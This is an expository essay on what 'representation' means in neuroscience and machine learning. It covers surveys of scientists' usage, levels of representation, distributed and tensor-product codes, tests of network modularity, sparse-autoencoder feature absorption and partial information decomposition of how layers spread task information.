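In the first three studies, neuroscientists and psychologists accepted the causal and informational descriptions, but on average they neither agreed nor disagreed that the activity represented the stimulus. Their answers clustered around the middle of the scale rather than splitting between strong agreement and strong disagreement. In the first study, the choice of description accounted for about 20% of the variation in the answers, while whether the activity was in a neuron or a brain area accounted for no more than 0.1%.

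Favela and Machery conclude that the concept of representation is both unclear and confused. In a podcast discussion, Middlebrooks's *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term ‘representation’?* (2025), Machery explains that a word is unclear when its users have few commitments about what follows from applying it, and confused when they use it for two different things. In this case, the two things are representations, which can be wrong, and natural signs such as smoke, which can't.

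Some of this goes further than the data, since failing to detect a difference does not show that there is none. The neuroscientists' answers about faces and houses leaned in the same direction as the psychologists', and a difference that large would arise by chance only about 6% of the time if their answers did not depend on what else the area responded to. Baker, in *Commentary on Favela and Machery*, points out another limit, which is that the scenario about the wider network concerned what the area does within a network, not what its activity is for. Baker suggests comparing a small network found in one species with a large, evolutionarily old one, which respondents would be more likely to connect with survival. Favela and Machery, in *Reply to Ben Baker*, doubt that mentioning evolution would have changed the answers, but they agree that this is a question for experiment.

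A reader who commented on Favela and Machery's *Precis of “Investigating the Concept of Representation”* raised a more serious problem: scientists may want to know much more about a brain area before they say that it has made a mistake. Favela and Machery concede that their data can't exclude this, but reply that the area's role in face processing is well known and that responding to a house does not seem to be its function. Scientists who gave neutral answers in the other studies may also have lacked information about the case while being clear about what the word means, just as a doctor may know exactly what a tumour is but be unable to tell from one X-ray whether a spot is one. Favela and Machery also acknowledge that they have no sample of AI researchers, so we can learn little from their results about how people use the word in machine learning.

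### Can a science use an imprecise concept?

The 2023 paper suggests either reforming the concept or eliminating it. In the precis, Favela and Machery consider both unlikely to succeed, because scientists pay little attention to philosophers' definitions and the word is already widely used. They add a third option, to accept the imprecision and study what it is good for. For example, biologists in different fields use "gene" loosely, and a more precise term might make it harder for them to talk to each other.

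Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa, in *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*, argue that the imprecision is unavoidable for now, as well as convenient. Scientists use a concept to gain some kind of knowledge, and Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa count this aim as part of the concept's definition. The aim of "neural representation" is to explain how nervous systems perceive, remember and decide. Nobody yet knows whether the right explanations will refer to single neurons, whole networks or processes that unfold over time, so a strict definition might exclude the states that turn out to matter. The aim still rules out some responses as representations. Pressing on your eye makes you see spots of light, because neurons in the retina respond to pressure as well as to light. Scientists say that these neurons represent light and not pressure, since only the response to light has to do with seeing.

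A commenter on their essay asks how scientists will recognise a successful explanation if they don't know what form it should take. The retina example partly answers this, since the aim was definite enough to exclude pressure. But the argument supports keeping the word open across a field, not leaving it vague within a single paper. An experimenter can say whether the evidence is a correlation or an effect on behaviour without knowing what form the final theory will take. In the discussion with Middlebrooks, the neuroscientist John Krakauer complains that one word covers both the information in neurons and the rich mental capacities that people lose in Alzheimer's disease. The philosopher Rosa Cao would let neuroscientists keep the word for the information in neurons, provided that nobody claims to have explained those mental capacities.

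Richmond (2023), in a commentary with the same title as the survey, raises a different objection: Favela and Machery showed that scientists aren't confident about sorting brain activity into representations and everything else, but a concept can be useful without sorting anything. Researchers model misinformation as a spreading virus and traffic as a fluid without having to decide whether misinformation is a virus or traffic is a fluid, and asking them in a survey wouldn't show whether the models are useful. Richmond recommends studying what people can do with a description, as psychologists have done by asking what predictions people make once they know what something is for. In a survey of this kind, researchers might tell half of a group of neuroscientists that a brain area represents faces and the other half that it responds to faces, then ask both what would happen if the area were damaged.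 If both halves made the same predictions, the word "represents" would have added nothing to the description.

Surveys of usage therefore show how little a reader can currently infer from the word. Someone who reads only that some activity represents a face can't assume that the activity occurs at any particular scale, that the brain uses it, or that it could misrepresent something. But surveys can't establish which definition to adopt. Even if every neuroscientist agreed that correlation was enough for representation, a correlation alone would not explain behaviour.

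### Correlation, causal role and purpose

Reviewers have instead sorted the published uses and asked what each is good for. Baker, Lansdell and Kording (2022), in *Three aspects of representation in neuroscience*, distinguish correlation, causal role and teleology, or purpose. Penn Today, a University of Pennsylvania news site, illustrates these with a mouse that sees a predator. A group of neurons fires whenever the predator is in view (correlation), the firing makes the mouse run or hide (causal role), and the mouse survives because of it, which is what the response is for (purpose). Early neuroscientists could do little more than record neural activity, so they mostly reported correlations. Newer methods that switch on chosen neurons made causal claims easier to test. Neuroscientists seldom discuss purpose openly, but according to Kording and Baker their reasoning often implies it.

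Pohl and colleagues (2026) divide the evidence more finely, asking whether a response is sensitive to a feature, specific to it, invariant to other features, and used downstream.

### Four aspects and three levels

Baker and colleagues (2026), a larger group that includes philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, add a stage between correlation and causal role. Their scheme has four aspects, which are the properties distinguished earlier: information, usefulness for the system's goals, a usable format and actual use. Its three levels differ in which of these aspects a researcher includes in the meaning of "representation".

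At level 1 (representations as information), a state represents whatever it depends on. Much of machine learning works at this level. Engineers call the activity of a hidden layer a representation of the input, then ask whether it is a good one, for instance whether it keeps everything the task needs and discards the rest. But this definition does not determine what a state is about. A cell in the primary visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one could represent an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects or texture, and at this level it plausibly represents all three. Level 1 also does not account for misrepresentation, and it is hard to apply to imagination, because it is unclear what a state would depend on when its object doesn't exist.

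At level 2, representations as usable, the state must be one the system could use. Baker and colleagues first ask for both useful information and a usable format, but then also allow either one alone, so researchers working at this level should say which version they mean. Level 2 supports explanations of how a system could possibly do a task. It also explains why brains process signals. Processing can't add to the information a signal carries about the world, but it can put that information into a form later stages can read. Level 2 also covers planning, since a mouse's place cells may run through a route the mouse has never taken, and this could help it later. However, researchers have to assume what the task is and what the later stages can read. Even the texture of a maze wall matters to a rat that could climb out and look for food elsewhere. A state may also be useful and readable without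 having any effect.

Level 3, representations as used, includes only states that have an effect. When someone judges the overall direction of a field of moving dots, many parts of the nervous system carry information about the direction of single dots or clusters, but perhaps only some of them contribute to the decision. Limiting representations to those that contribute supports explanations of how the system actually works. It also lets researchers trace a particular mistake to the state that caused it. The effect need not show in behaviour, since one part of the brain may use a state to hold something in memory that the animal never acts on.

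But causes are hard to isolate in a brain, and finding one doesn't settle what it represents. Researchers have known for decades that part of a frog's brain responds to small dark moving spots and helps trigger the strike at prey, but they still disagree about whether it represents food or small moving objects. Level 3 also misses states that the system doesn't use yet. For example, someone who has memorised the sound of a foreign phrase can't yet use that memory to understand anyone, but it may guide their replies once they have learned the language.

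Whether the retina represents object identity depends on the level. The signals that leave the eye differ between a cup and a hammer, so at level 1 they represent which object is in view. At level 2 the answer depends on the reader. The retina represents the object's identity for the rest of the person's visual system, which can identify the object, but not for a simple reader that can only add up weighted signals, which can't do so reliably. Baker and colleagues compare this to an encrypted file, which one could say represents its contents only for people who can decrypt it. At level 3 the signals clearly affect which object the person recognises, so they are used, although this alone doesn't show that they are about objects rather than patterns of light. One researcher can therefore deny that the retina represents objects, with a simple reader in mind, while another asserts it because the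 brain uses the signals, without the two disagreeing about any facts about the eye.

The reader, or user, can be outside the animal. An engineer might use recordings of someone's brain activity as a signature to unlock a device. For the engineer, the activity indicates who the person is, regardless of what it represents in that person's brain.

Baker and colleagues do not rank the levels, and they think good research takes place at all three. At a 2024 conference, they explained the scheme to visitors at their poster and asked them at which level they thought about representations and at which they published. The answers varied, but nobody claimed to publish at a higher level than the one at which they thought. The poll was small and informal, but it suggests another explanation for the neutral answers that Favela and Machery received. Scientists who think of representations as used would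 want to know what happens when someone alters the activity. The scenarios described recordings, and the one about a wider network added only that the area was connected to it.

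## Whether distributed representations can be split into parts

The scientists in Favela and Machery's survey gave much the same answers about a single neuron as about a whole brain area, but the difference matters when we try to find out what a particular network represents. We can study the units one at a time if each stands for one thing. If only patterns across many units have content, we need another way to divide the network into parts, and there may not be one.

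### Imprecise units and precise patterns

The simplest scheme gives each item its own unit. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart call this a local representation in their 1986 chapter *Distributed Representations*. In a distributed representation, a pattern of activity over many units represents each item, and each unit helps represent many items.

Suppose that an animal can be at any of eight places around a circular track. A local scheme would use eight units. Four are enough if each unit comes on for half of the track and the halves overlap:

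| Place | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | on | off | off | off |
| 2 | on | on | off | off |
| 3 | on | on | on | off |
| 4 | on | on | on | on |
| 5 | off | on | on | on |
| 6 | off | off | on | on |
| 7 | off | off | off | on |
| 8 | off | off | off | off |

Every place has its own pattern, so the four units together carry all 3 bits. Each unit alone carries 1 bit. When B is on, the animal could be at place 2, 3, 4 or 5, and no unit stands for place 3. If we remove B, we can no longer tell place 1 from place 2 or place 5 from place 6, but the other four places keep distinct patterns. The remaining units carry 2.5 bits, so B adds only half a bit.

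Hinton and colleagues call this coarse coding, and show that it becomes more efficient when items vary in more ways. They measure accuracy, a, by the number of different patterns that appear as an item moves a standard distance. With n units, each covering a zone of radius r in a space of k dimensions:

a ∝ n·r^(k−1)

For an edge whose position and orientation vary in six dimensions, doubling the radius of each unit's zone makes the code 2⁵, or 32, times as accurate. If each unit had a small zone to itself, accuracy would grow only with the kth root of the number of units, where k is the number of dimensions. But broad zones work badly when several items are present at once. For example, two animals at places 1 and 3 would switch on units A, B and C, which is also the pattern for one animal at place 3.

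Neighbouring places have similar patterns, so what the network learns about one tends to carry over to the next. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions. Learning this changes the connections from the units that are active for chimpanzees. Many of those units are also active for gorillas, so the network will tend to respond as if gorillas like onions too.

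Unit B at least has a simple description, "places 2 to 5". A trained unit may not have one, because training only has to make the whole pattern useful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes NETtalk, a 1987 network that learned to read English text aloud. It distinguished vowels from consonants by two characteristic patterns across all its hidden units, with no unit reserved for either. Distributed representations can still be confined to separate parts of a system. Hinton and colleagues expected a brain to use separate modules for things as different as mental images and sentence structures, with distributed representations inside each module.

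### Can a pattern have constituents?

A written sentence has parts, or constituents, which keep their meanings when we rearrange them. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* points out that the content of "Mary loves John" depends on the content of "loves" but not on that of "neighbor". In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that mental representations must have this combinatorial structure, and that connectionist models, the neural networks of the time, did not require it. Their best-known argument concerns systematicity. Anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". This is easy to explain if both thoughts contain the same parts in a different order, but one can train a network to recognise the first sentence and not the second.

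The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two replies. First, a programmer can also write a conventional symbolic program that handles only the first sentence, so symbols alone do not guarantee systematicity either. Second, a brain is a neural network, so if no neural network could be systematic, no brain could be either. Both replies are good, but neither shows whether a distributed pattern can have constituents.

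Paul Smolensky, in *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, showed that it can. The method, called the tensor product representation, multiplies the pattern for each item by a pattern for its role and adds the results. Let J and M be the patterns for John and Mary, let the role of lover be (1, 1), and let the role of loved be (1, −1). We then need two groups of units:

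| Sentence | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| John loves Mary | J + M | J − M |
| Mary loves John | M + J | M − J |

Both people affect both groups, so neither group represents the lover alone. Adding the two groups and halving the result still recovers the lover exactly, and subtracting the second from the first and halving recovers the loved. The pattern therefore contains the constituents, but not in the way that a written sentence contains the word "John". According to the encyclopedia, a network can process such patterns correctly without extracting the constituents.

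In this example we chose the roles ourselves, so we can recover the parts exactly. Smolensky (1988) expected the parts of most distributed patterns to be less exact, and illustrated this with Pylyshyn's suggestion that we find a network's representation of coffee by subtracting the pattern for a cup without coffee from the pattern for a cup with coffee. What remains might be units for a brown liquid with a flat top, a brown liquid with curved sides, a hot liquid, a burnt smell, and a brown liquid touching porcelain. These units represent coffee only as we find it in a cup. Starting with a can of coffee would leave something else, perhaps a dry brown powder touching metal. The unit for brown liquid touching porcelain belongs to the combination of cup and coffee, not to either one alone.

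So the constituents are approximate, and their make-up depends on the context. Smolensky thought this was good enough, because the various coffee patterns resemble each other, which makes the network treat them similarly. To test this claim, we could find the coffee pattern using inputs about cups, then remove it when the input is about cans. The effect should be weaker than it was for cups, but it should not disappear.

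### Sixteen facts in one small network

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, drew a more radical conclusion from distributed storage. In everyday psychology, we treat beliefs as separate states that can each have their own effects, an assumption they call propositional modularity. If Alice wants to send some emails and to talk to her assistant, and believes she can do either at the office, we assume that there is a fact about which of these reasons took her there. We also assume that Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator.

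Ramsey and colleagues trained a network with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit to judge whether 16 propositions, such as "dogs have fur", were true. Training continued until the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also correctly accepted "cats have legs" and rejected "cats have scales", which were not among the 16. They then trained a second network in the same way on the same propositions plus one more. Its weights differed from those of the first in many places, and no particular difference corresponded to the added proposition. Because each weight helped to store many propositions, they concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the stored proposition about dogs' fur played a part in a given answer. They argued that if human memory worked like this, beliefs in the everyday sense would not exist, but they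 did not argue that it does work like this.

The comparison between the two networks is weaker evidence than it seems, because networks that start from different random weights usually end up with different weights even if they learn exactly the same propositions. We should therefore expect widespread differences however the knowledge is organised. A better test would look for a change to one network that reverses its answer about dogs' fur without changing the other 15 answers. Even if that change involved every weight, it would still identify something that we could add or remove separately.

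Others replied that Ramsey and colleagues had looked for discrete representations at the wrong level. Smolensky argued that a system can be continuous at the level of units and weights and still show discrete categories when we analyse it at a higher level. According to the encyclopedia, Shea proposed in 2007 that the vehicles of content are clusters of activation patterns, not individual units or the weights between them. NETtalk's clusters for vowels and consonants are an example. On this view, two networks with quite different weights can share a representation if their patterns cluster in the same way.

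This reply seems right about categories, but it only partly answers the point about beliefs. Clusters form among active states. Henry's belief about the keys is supposed to exist even while he is thinking about something else, when its pattern isn't active and only the weights remain. Showing that stored beliefs are separate would still require an experiment on the weights.

### Strong and weak interactions

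So far we have looked for parts by asking what each one stands for. We can also ask which elements affect each other most. Herbert Simon, who worked in both economics and psychology, argued in 1962 that most complex systems are nearly decomposable, meaning that the interactions inside each part are much stronger than those between parts. Suppose that four units repeatedly average their activations. Each row of this matrix gives the weights that a unit places on the current activations when it computes its next one:

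| | A₁ | A₂ | B₁ | B₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| A₂ | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| B₁ | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| B₂ | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.50 |

After one step, the difference between A₁ and A₂ shrinks to 4% of its original size, because 0.50 − 0.46 = 0.04. The difference between the average of the As and the average of the Bs shrinks only to 92%, and takes about 39 steps to fall to 4%. We can therefore study each pair separately in the short run, though over many steps the pairs affect each other, but only through their averages.

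If each unit instead gives itself a weight of 0.28 and each of the others 0.24, every difference shrinks to 4% of its size in one step. A₁ is then no closer to A₂ than to B₁, so the pairs have disappeared. The philosopher Andy Clark used the term "continuous reciprocal causation" for systems in which many components affect each other at the same time, as musicians do when they improvise together. Michael Wheeler used this idea to argue against representation. He argued that we can explain behaviour by representations only if we can identify parts that make distinct contributions, with some producing signals and others using them. Where feedback is strong and constantly changing, there are no such parts to carry the contents.

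Wheeler's argument depends on how we look for the parts. In the evenly mixed system, no group of units is separate, but the average of all four units and the differences between them evolve independently of each other. Any linear system with a symmetric matrix like these has a set of combinations of its units that don't interact, however strong the feedback between the units. Real networks are not linear, so they may not have such combinations, and independent combinations need not represent anything. But finding that every unit affects every other unit does not show that the system has no parts. Even where Wheeler is right about the parts, the state of the whole loop could still represent something, although we could not say what each piece contributes.

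### Looking for parts in other coordinates

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, test this directly. They treat the activations of a layer as a list of numbers h and look for a matrix Q that turns it into three blocks:

Q·h = (z_A, z_B, z_rest)

The aim is to find a matrix that transforms the activations into three blocks: one that serves function A, one that serves function B, and one that holds everything else. The matrix can be one of three kinds. A permutation only reorders the units, so it works only if different units serve different functions. An orthogonal matrix rotates the space of activations, so each number in a block can be a mixture of many units. In the example of John and Mary, a rotation would separate the lover from the loved, but a permutation would not. A general invertible matrix can also stretch the space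 and change the angles between directions.

To find out whether the network uses the blocks, they set one to zero at every time step, convert the result back into activations and let the network continue. They are looking for a double dissociation, in which removing one block harms one task and removing the other block harms the other task. Their index is:

DDI = max(0, min(S₁, S₂) − max(C₁, C₂))

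Here S₁ and S₂ are the drops in accuracy on the tasks that the removals should harm, and C₁ and C₂ are the drops on the tasks they should spare. If the removals lower accuracy by 40 and 39 percentage points on the tasks they should harm, and by 4 and 3 points on the tasks they should spare, the index is 0.39 − 0.04 = 0.35.

They trained networks of 256 units on 11 tasks, including pointing away from a stimulus and reporting the stronger of two stimuli. Some used the softplus activation function, whose output is never negative, and others used tanh, whose output lies between −1 and 1. For those two tasks, the index was:

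| Parts | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Blocks found by rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Blocks found by a general linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

A rotation reveals separate parts for the two tasks in the tanh network, which looking only at individual units would miss. These networks are recurrent, meaning their units feed back to each other at every step, so feedback alone does not prevent the split. Shared computation does seem to prevent it. When Saha and colleagues tried to separate the stronger-stimulus task from a version with a delay between the stimuli, the index never rose above about 0.05, even with the most favourable settings.

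Another experiment gave networks information about motion and colour at the same time, with a signal indicating which to report. Splits based on groups of units or on rotations gave an index near zero. A general linear map with 15 dimensions for each block gave about 0.28, and removing the motion block lowered accuracy on motion by about 39% and on colour by less than 4%. The map's flexibility alone does not seem to explain this split, because random maps that stretched the space by the same amounts gave an index of about 0.001, and maps fitted to shuffled answers gave 0.01.

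The same experiment contains a clear example of information that is present but not used. Saha and colleagues also found the single direction in activation space that best predicted the motion and the one that best predicted the colour. Each accounted for about three quarters of the variation, but removing either one changed accuracy by less than 0.5%.

Their results for larger models are weaker evidence. In one vision model, they looked for separate blocks for a picture's content and its artistic style. They found each picture's 99 nearest neighbours within each block and counted how many shared its style. With a permutation, the count was only 1.1 times as high in the style block as in the content block, while with a rotation it was 7 times as high, and with a general map 16 times. Syntax and meaning could be separated in a similar way in language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters.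 The abstract describes these as dissociations under ablation, but for the vision and language models Saha and colleagues measured only what one can retrieve from each block. They did not remove a block and check what the model could no longer do. The results therefore show that the information is separable, but not whether the models use it separately. Some of the general maps also stretched certain directions about ten thousand times more than others. A later layer that receives a little noise might be unable to read a distinction that appears only after so much stretching.

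### One component for each class

Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, ask whether smaller pieces of a network could do what the whole network does. They study classifiers, which sort inputs into classes, and build a component for each class by keeping some of the original units and switching off the rest. The answer is the class whose component gives the highest score. They argue that average accuracy is too easy a test because most inputs are far from the decision boundaries, near which a small change would alter the answer. They therefore test the inputs for which the network's two highest scores are closest together.

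A network is decomposable, by their definition, if it has components that meet three conditions:

- near the boundary, they disagree with the original network on at most a fraction ε of inputs
- for any two components i and j, |Sᵢ ∩ Sⱼ| / |Sᵢ ∪ Sⱼ| ≤ γ, where S is the set of units that a component uses
- each component uses at most a fraction 1 − η of the units

They set ε to 0.1, γ to 0.5 and η to 0.3, and counted the closest 20% of inputs as near the boundary. The main tests used BERT, a language model, in a small version trained to classify text:

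| Task and method | Disagreement | Largest overlap | Decomposable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 kinds of encyclopedia entry, with learned selections of units | 0.05 | 0.36 | yes |
| 4 kinds of news story, with learned selections of units | 0.21 | 0.40 | no |
| 14 kinds of encyclopedia entry, with a standard method that removes single weights | 0.01 | 0.99 | no |

The last row shows why the definition needs a condition on overlap. Those components reproduced the network's decisions almost perfectly, but they were nearly identical, so nothing had been divided. Two vision models failed in every configuration because components with little overlap made too many different decisions, while those that made the same decisions overlapped almost completely.

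The one success needs some qualification. The learned components each kept half of the units and had an overlap of 0.36. Two random halves would share about a quarter of the units and cover about three quarters between them, giving an overlap of one third. The measured overlap therefore shows that the components differ, but not that they specialise. If random halves also reproduced the network's decisions, it would be because many units carry the same information. Coverage was also partial, which the average does not show. The best component disagreed with the original network on under 2% of inputs near the boundary and the worst on 51%, but choosing the highest score among all 14 made up for many of the individual errors.

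Lee and colleagues conclude that architecture determines whether a model can be decomposed, and that language models can be but vision models are hard to decompose. Their results make this doubtful, since their method failed on news stories with the same language model. The method also switches whole units on and off, and Saha and colleagues found that content and style in a vision model could not be separated by unit, only after a change of coordinates. Object classes may behave differently from content and style, but the failure on vision models shows only that this method did not find suitable groups of units.

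### Dictionaries of features

Both of these methods need a researcher to name the functions or classes in advance. Sparse autoencoders, which interpretability researchers have used widely since 2023, look for parts without being told what they are. An autoencoder of this kind learns a dictionary of directions dᵢ and describes each list of activations x as a sum of a few of them. Training minimises:

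‖x − Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The strength fᵢ of each direction is zero or positive. The first term penalises inaccurate descriptions, and the second penalises using many directions at once. The dictionary usually has far more directions than the layer has units, because researchers hypothesise that networks store extra features by letting their directions overlap a little. As with coarse coding, this works only if few features are active at a time. Researchers then label each direction by examining the inputs that activate it. In 2024, a team at Anthropic trained a dictionary of 34 million features on one of the company's Claude models, and many of the features seemed to have clear meanings.

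The penalty can also produce misleading features. Suppose a language model has one direction for words that begin with "s" and another, at right angles to it, for the word "short". Representing "short" takes both, each with a strength of 1, so the penalty is 2λ. If the dictionary instead contains a "short" feature that points halfway between them, that feature alone can represent the word with a strength of √2, and the penalty falls to about 1.41λ. The "s" feature still activates for other words that begin with "s", but not for "short". David Chanin and colleagues described this in 2024 and called it feature absorption. They found that features that seemed to track the first letter of a word did not activate on particular words that began with that letter.

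Absorption looks like partial coverage, but the gap may be in the dictionary rather than the model. A probe can still find the first letter of "short" in the model's activations. Someone who relied on the feature alone would wrongly conclude that the model encodes the first letter of most "s" words but not of "short". Removing the feature experimentally would lead to the same mistake, since the feature is already inactive on "short" and removing it has no effect there.

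A more general problem is that dictionary features may not be the network's real parts. Suppose that a model represents coloured shapes by combining one of three colours with one of three shapes. Six features would be enough to describe this, but each coloured shape would need two of them. A dictionary with nine features, one for each combination, would need only one at a time, so the sparsity penalty favours it. That dictionary would have no feature for "red", although the model uses red as a part. A dictionary with one feature for every training example would describe the data perfectly without dividing the representations into parts at all. The number of parts we find therefore depends partly on how large we make the dictionary.

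Despite these problems, it is still reasonable to claim that networks represent many things as directions. Researchers have found numerous examples, and in some cases changing the direction changes the output as expected. A much stronger claim is that a network's whole computation consists of such directions, each with a meaning people can understand, so that a large enough dictionary of them would describe everything the network does. This is doubtful, because some of the computation may not fit in any such dictionary. A network might count how many times it has repeated some internal step, and someone who looked only at the inputs that activated the count could not tell what it meant. A chess program that searches thousands of continuations may choose one move over another because of the search as a whole, without any state that represents the reason. Ramsey and colleagues made a similar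 point about their 16 propositions, but the chess example shows that it can hold even when many of the system's other states, such as its record of where the pieces are, have clear contents.

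## Measuring how task information is spread over neurons

We can choose one variable that matters for a network's task, such as the label of a photograph, and ask how information about it is spread over the units of a layer, instead of looking for parts with their own meanings. One unit may hold all the information, several may each hold a copy, or it may be available only from a combination of units. Mutual information doesn't distinguish these cases well enough, even for two units.

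### Two codes with the same mutual information

In the example of the dot on a screen, unit A indicates whether the dot is on the left, and unit B indicates whether it is in the upper half. Suppose two other units, E and F, together encode the same information differently. Each has four activation levels, enough for two binary digits. The first digit is the same in both units and indicates whether the dot is on the left. The second digit is random in each unit taken alone, but the two second digits differ exactly when the dot is in the upper half.

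| | A and B | E and F |
|---|---|---|
| Information in the first unit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Information in the second unit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Information in both together | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Lost if we remove the first unit | the side | the height |
| Lost if we remove the second unit | the height | the height |

All three measurements agree, but the codes behave differently when a unit fails. E and F hold the side redundantly, since either of them gives it. They hold the height synergistically, since it takes both. The natural way to look for such effects is to subtract the information in the single units from the information in the pair. However, as Ehrlich and colleagues point out, this yields only a difference:

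I(T;S₁,S₂) − I(T;S₁) − I(T;S₂) = synergy − redundancy

Here T is the target, the variable we want to know about, and S₁ and S₂ are the units. Both codes give 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. A and B have no synergy or redundancy, while E and F have 1 bit of each, which cancel.

Researchers used this difference for decades under the names "interaction information" and "co-information" (*Redundancy and synergy in dual decompositions of mutual information gain*, 2016). Its usual extension to three units is even harder to interpret. *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (Williams and Beer, 2010) calculates it for three units that are all copies of the target, and for three units that reveal the target only when we know all of them. It is +1 bit in both cases, although the first is purely redundant and the second purely synergistic.

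### Partial information decomposition

Williams and Beer proposed splitting the information into pieces that don't overlap, a method now called partial information decomposition. For two units there are four pieces: redundant information (Red), information unique to each unit (Unq₁ and Unq₂), and synergistic information (Syn). They must add up to the ordinary mutual informations:

I(T;S₁) = Red + Unq₁

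I(T;S₂) = Red + Unq₂

I(T;S₁,S₂) = Red + Unq₁ + Unq₂ + Syn

These are three equations with four unknowns, so we have to define one of the pieces before we can calculate the others. Williams and Beer define redundancy. For each value t that the target can take, they calculate how much each unit tells us about that value, take the smaller amount, and average over the values:

Red = Σₜ p(t) · min[I(t;S₁), I(t;S₂)]

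Suppose first that both units copy a target that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Each unit provides 1 bit about either value, so Red is 1 bit. Each unit carries 1 bit in total, so neither has any unique information. The pair also carries 1 bit in total, so there is no synergy.

Now suppose that the two units are independent and the target is 1 when exactly one of them is on, which is the exclusive-or (XOR) rule. If we know only that the first unit is on, the target is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. Each unit alone therefore provides 0 bits about the target, so Red, Unq₁ and Unq₂ are all 0. The pair determines the target, so Syn is 1 bit.

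With more units there are also mixed pieces. For example, some information may be available either from unit 3 alone or from units 1 and 2 together. Williams and Beer label such a piece by listing the smallest groups that provide it, in this case {3}{1,2}.

### How many units it takes to read a piece

Ehrlich and colleagues use the decomposition to summarise a whole layer in one number. They first give each piece a degree of synergy, m, which is the size of the smallest group of units that provides it. The piece {3}{1,2} has a degree of 1, because unit 3 is enough, and the piece {1,2}{3,4,5} has a degree of 2. Representational complexity, C, is the average degree, with each piece weighted by its share of the information:

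C = Σ (information in the piece × m) / I(T;S)

S in the denominator stands for all the units together. With two units, only the synergistic piece has a degree of 2, so the formula reduces to C = 1 + Syn / I(T;S₁,S₂).

They take their definition of redundancy from *Introducing a differentiable measure of pointwise shared information* (Makkeh, Gutknecht and Wibral, 2020) rather than from Williams and Beer. Makkeh, Gutknecht and Wibral reason that if two units share some information, we should be able to get it from a statement we could verify by looking at either unit alone. When A and B are both on, that statement is "A is on or B is on". The redundant information is the information this statement gives about the target.

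When the dot is in the upper left, both units are on. The statement excludes only the lower right, so the probability of the upper left rises from 1/4 to 1/3. The redundancy is log₂(1/3 ÷ 1/4), or about 0.42 bits, and is the same by symmetry for the other three quarters. Each unit carries 1 bit, so 0.58 bits are unique to each. The synergy is 2 − 0.42 − 0.58 − 0.58 = 0.42 bits, and C is 1 + 0.42/2 = 1.21.

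Ehrlich and colleagues report the same value for a code that stores two binary digits twice over in four units. Their other examples range from codes in which single units are enough to codes that need nearly every unit:

| Code | C |
|---|---|
| 4 labels, one unit reserved for each (a one-hot code) | 1 |
| 16 labels, one unit reserved for each | 1 |
| 4 labels as two binary digits, each digit copied in two units | 1.21 |
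| 16 labels as four binary digits in four units | 1.67 |
| XOR of two units with eight levels each, split into high and low | 1.89 |
| Three-way version of XOR, with three eight-level units | 2.83 |

Sixteen labels have a complexity of 1.67 when represented in four units but 1 in sixteen units. Ehrlich and colleagues conclude that a layer has to use more synergy as it approaches its storage limit. Even a single bit can be highly synergistic, as in the XOR code.

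XOR has a complexity below 2, rather than exactly 2 as we might expect, because the redundancy can be negative. Suppose that two on-off units are both off, so that the correct answer is 0. The statement "the first is off or the second is off" leaves three possible combinations, and the answer is 0 in only one of them. The probability of the correct answer falls from 1/2 to 1/3, so the redundancy is −0.58 bits. This makes the synergy only 0.42 bits and C about 1.42. With eight levels, each level is rarer and the statement is less misleading, which brings C closer to 2. Makkeh and colleagues accept negative values and interpret them as misinformation, which would make a rational person more likely to predict wrongly.

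The complexity C measures how many units jointly hold a piece of information, not how long it takes to find them. In the one-hot code for four equally likely labels, C is 1 because, whatever the label, the one active unit identifies it. A unit chosen in advance would not be enough, since each carries only 0.81 of the 2 bits. Someone who didn't know which unit was active and checked them one by one would need 2.25 checks on average, whereas with A and B they would always need two.

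### Why the units need so few levels

An earlier attempt to measure information in trained networks went wrong before it addressed how units share that information. In 2017, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby sorted the activations of hidden layers into bins and estimated how much information each layer carried about the input and about the label. They plotted these two quantities against each other in what they called the information plane, and reported that layers first gained information about the label and later lost information about the input.

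Andrew Saxe and colleagues, and separately Ziv Goldfeld and colleagues, showed in 2019 that these were not estimates of the true mutual information. An ordinary network is deterministic and almost never turns two different images into exactly the same activations, so the exact activations identify the image and therefore its label. For ten equally common digits, every layer therefore carries the full 3.32 bits about the label, even before training. Binning, which was done only in the analysis, discarded differences that remained in the network's activations. Ehrlich and colleagues explain that the curves show, at best, how images cluster in the space of activations.

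To avoid this problem, the network itself has to lose information. Goldfeld and colleagues added noise to each activation. Ehrlich and colleagues restricted each unit to eight levels, or four in some tests, during both training and analysis. Five units with eight levels have 32,768 possible patterns, fewer than the 60,000 training images, so some images have to share a pattern. The mutual information is then finite and can change during training. However, the results concern networks with much coarser activations than those in ordinary use.

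### The fall of complexity during training

The main experiments used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The network narrowed from 784 input pixels to three layers of five units each, then a one-hot output of ten units. Ehrlich and colleagues trained it 20 times from different random weights, and on average it classified 99.9% of the training images and 95.1% of new images correctly. In all three narrow layers, C with respect to the label fell over training, and it was lower in later layers.

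One possible explanation is that the hidden layers simply come to resemble the output, which has a complexity of 1. To test this, they trained networks to output the digit in binary on four units, a code with a complexity of 1.46. C rose briefly after about ten passes through the training images, then fell below 1.46 in the hidden layers. Copying the output's format can't explain a value that low.

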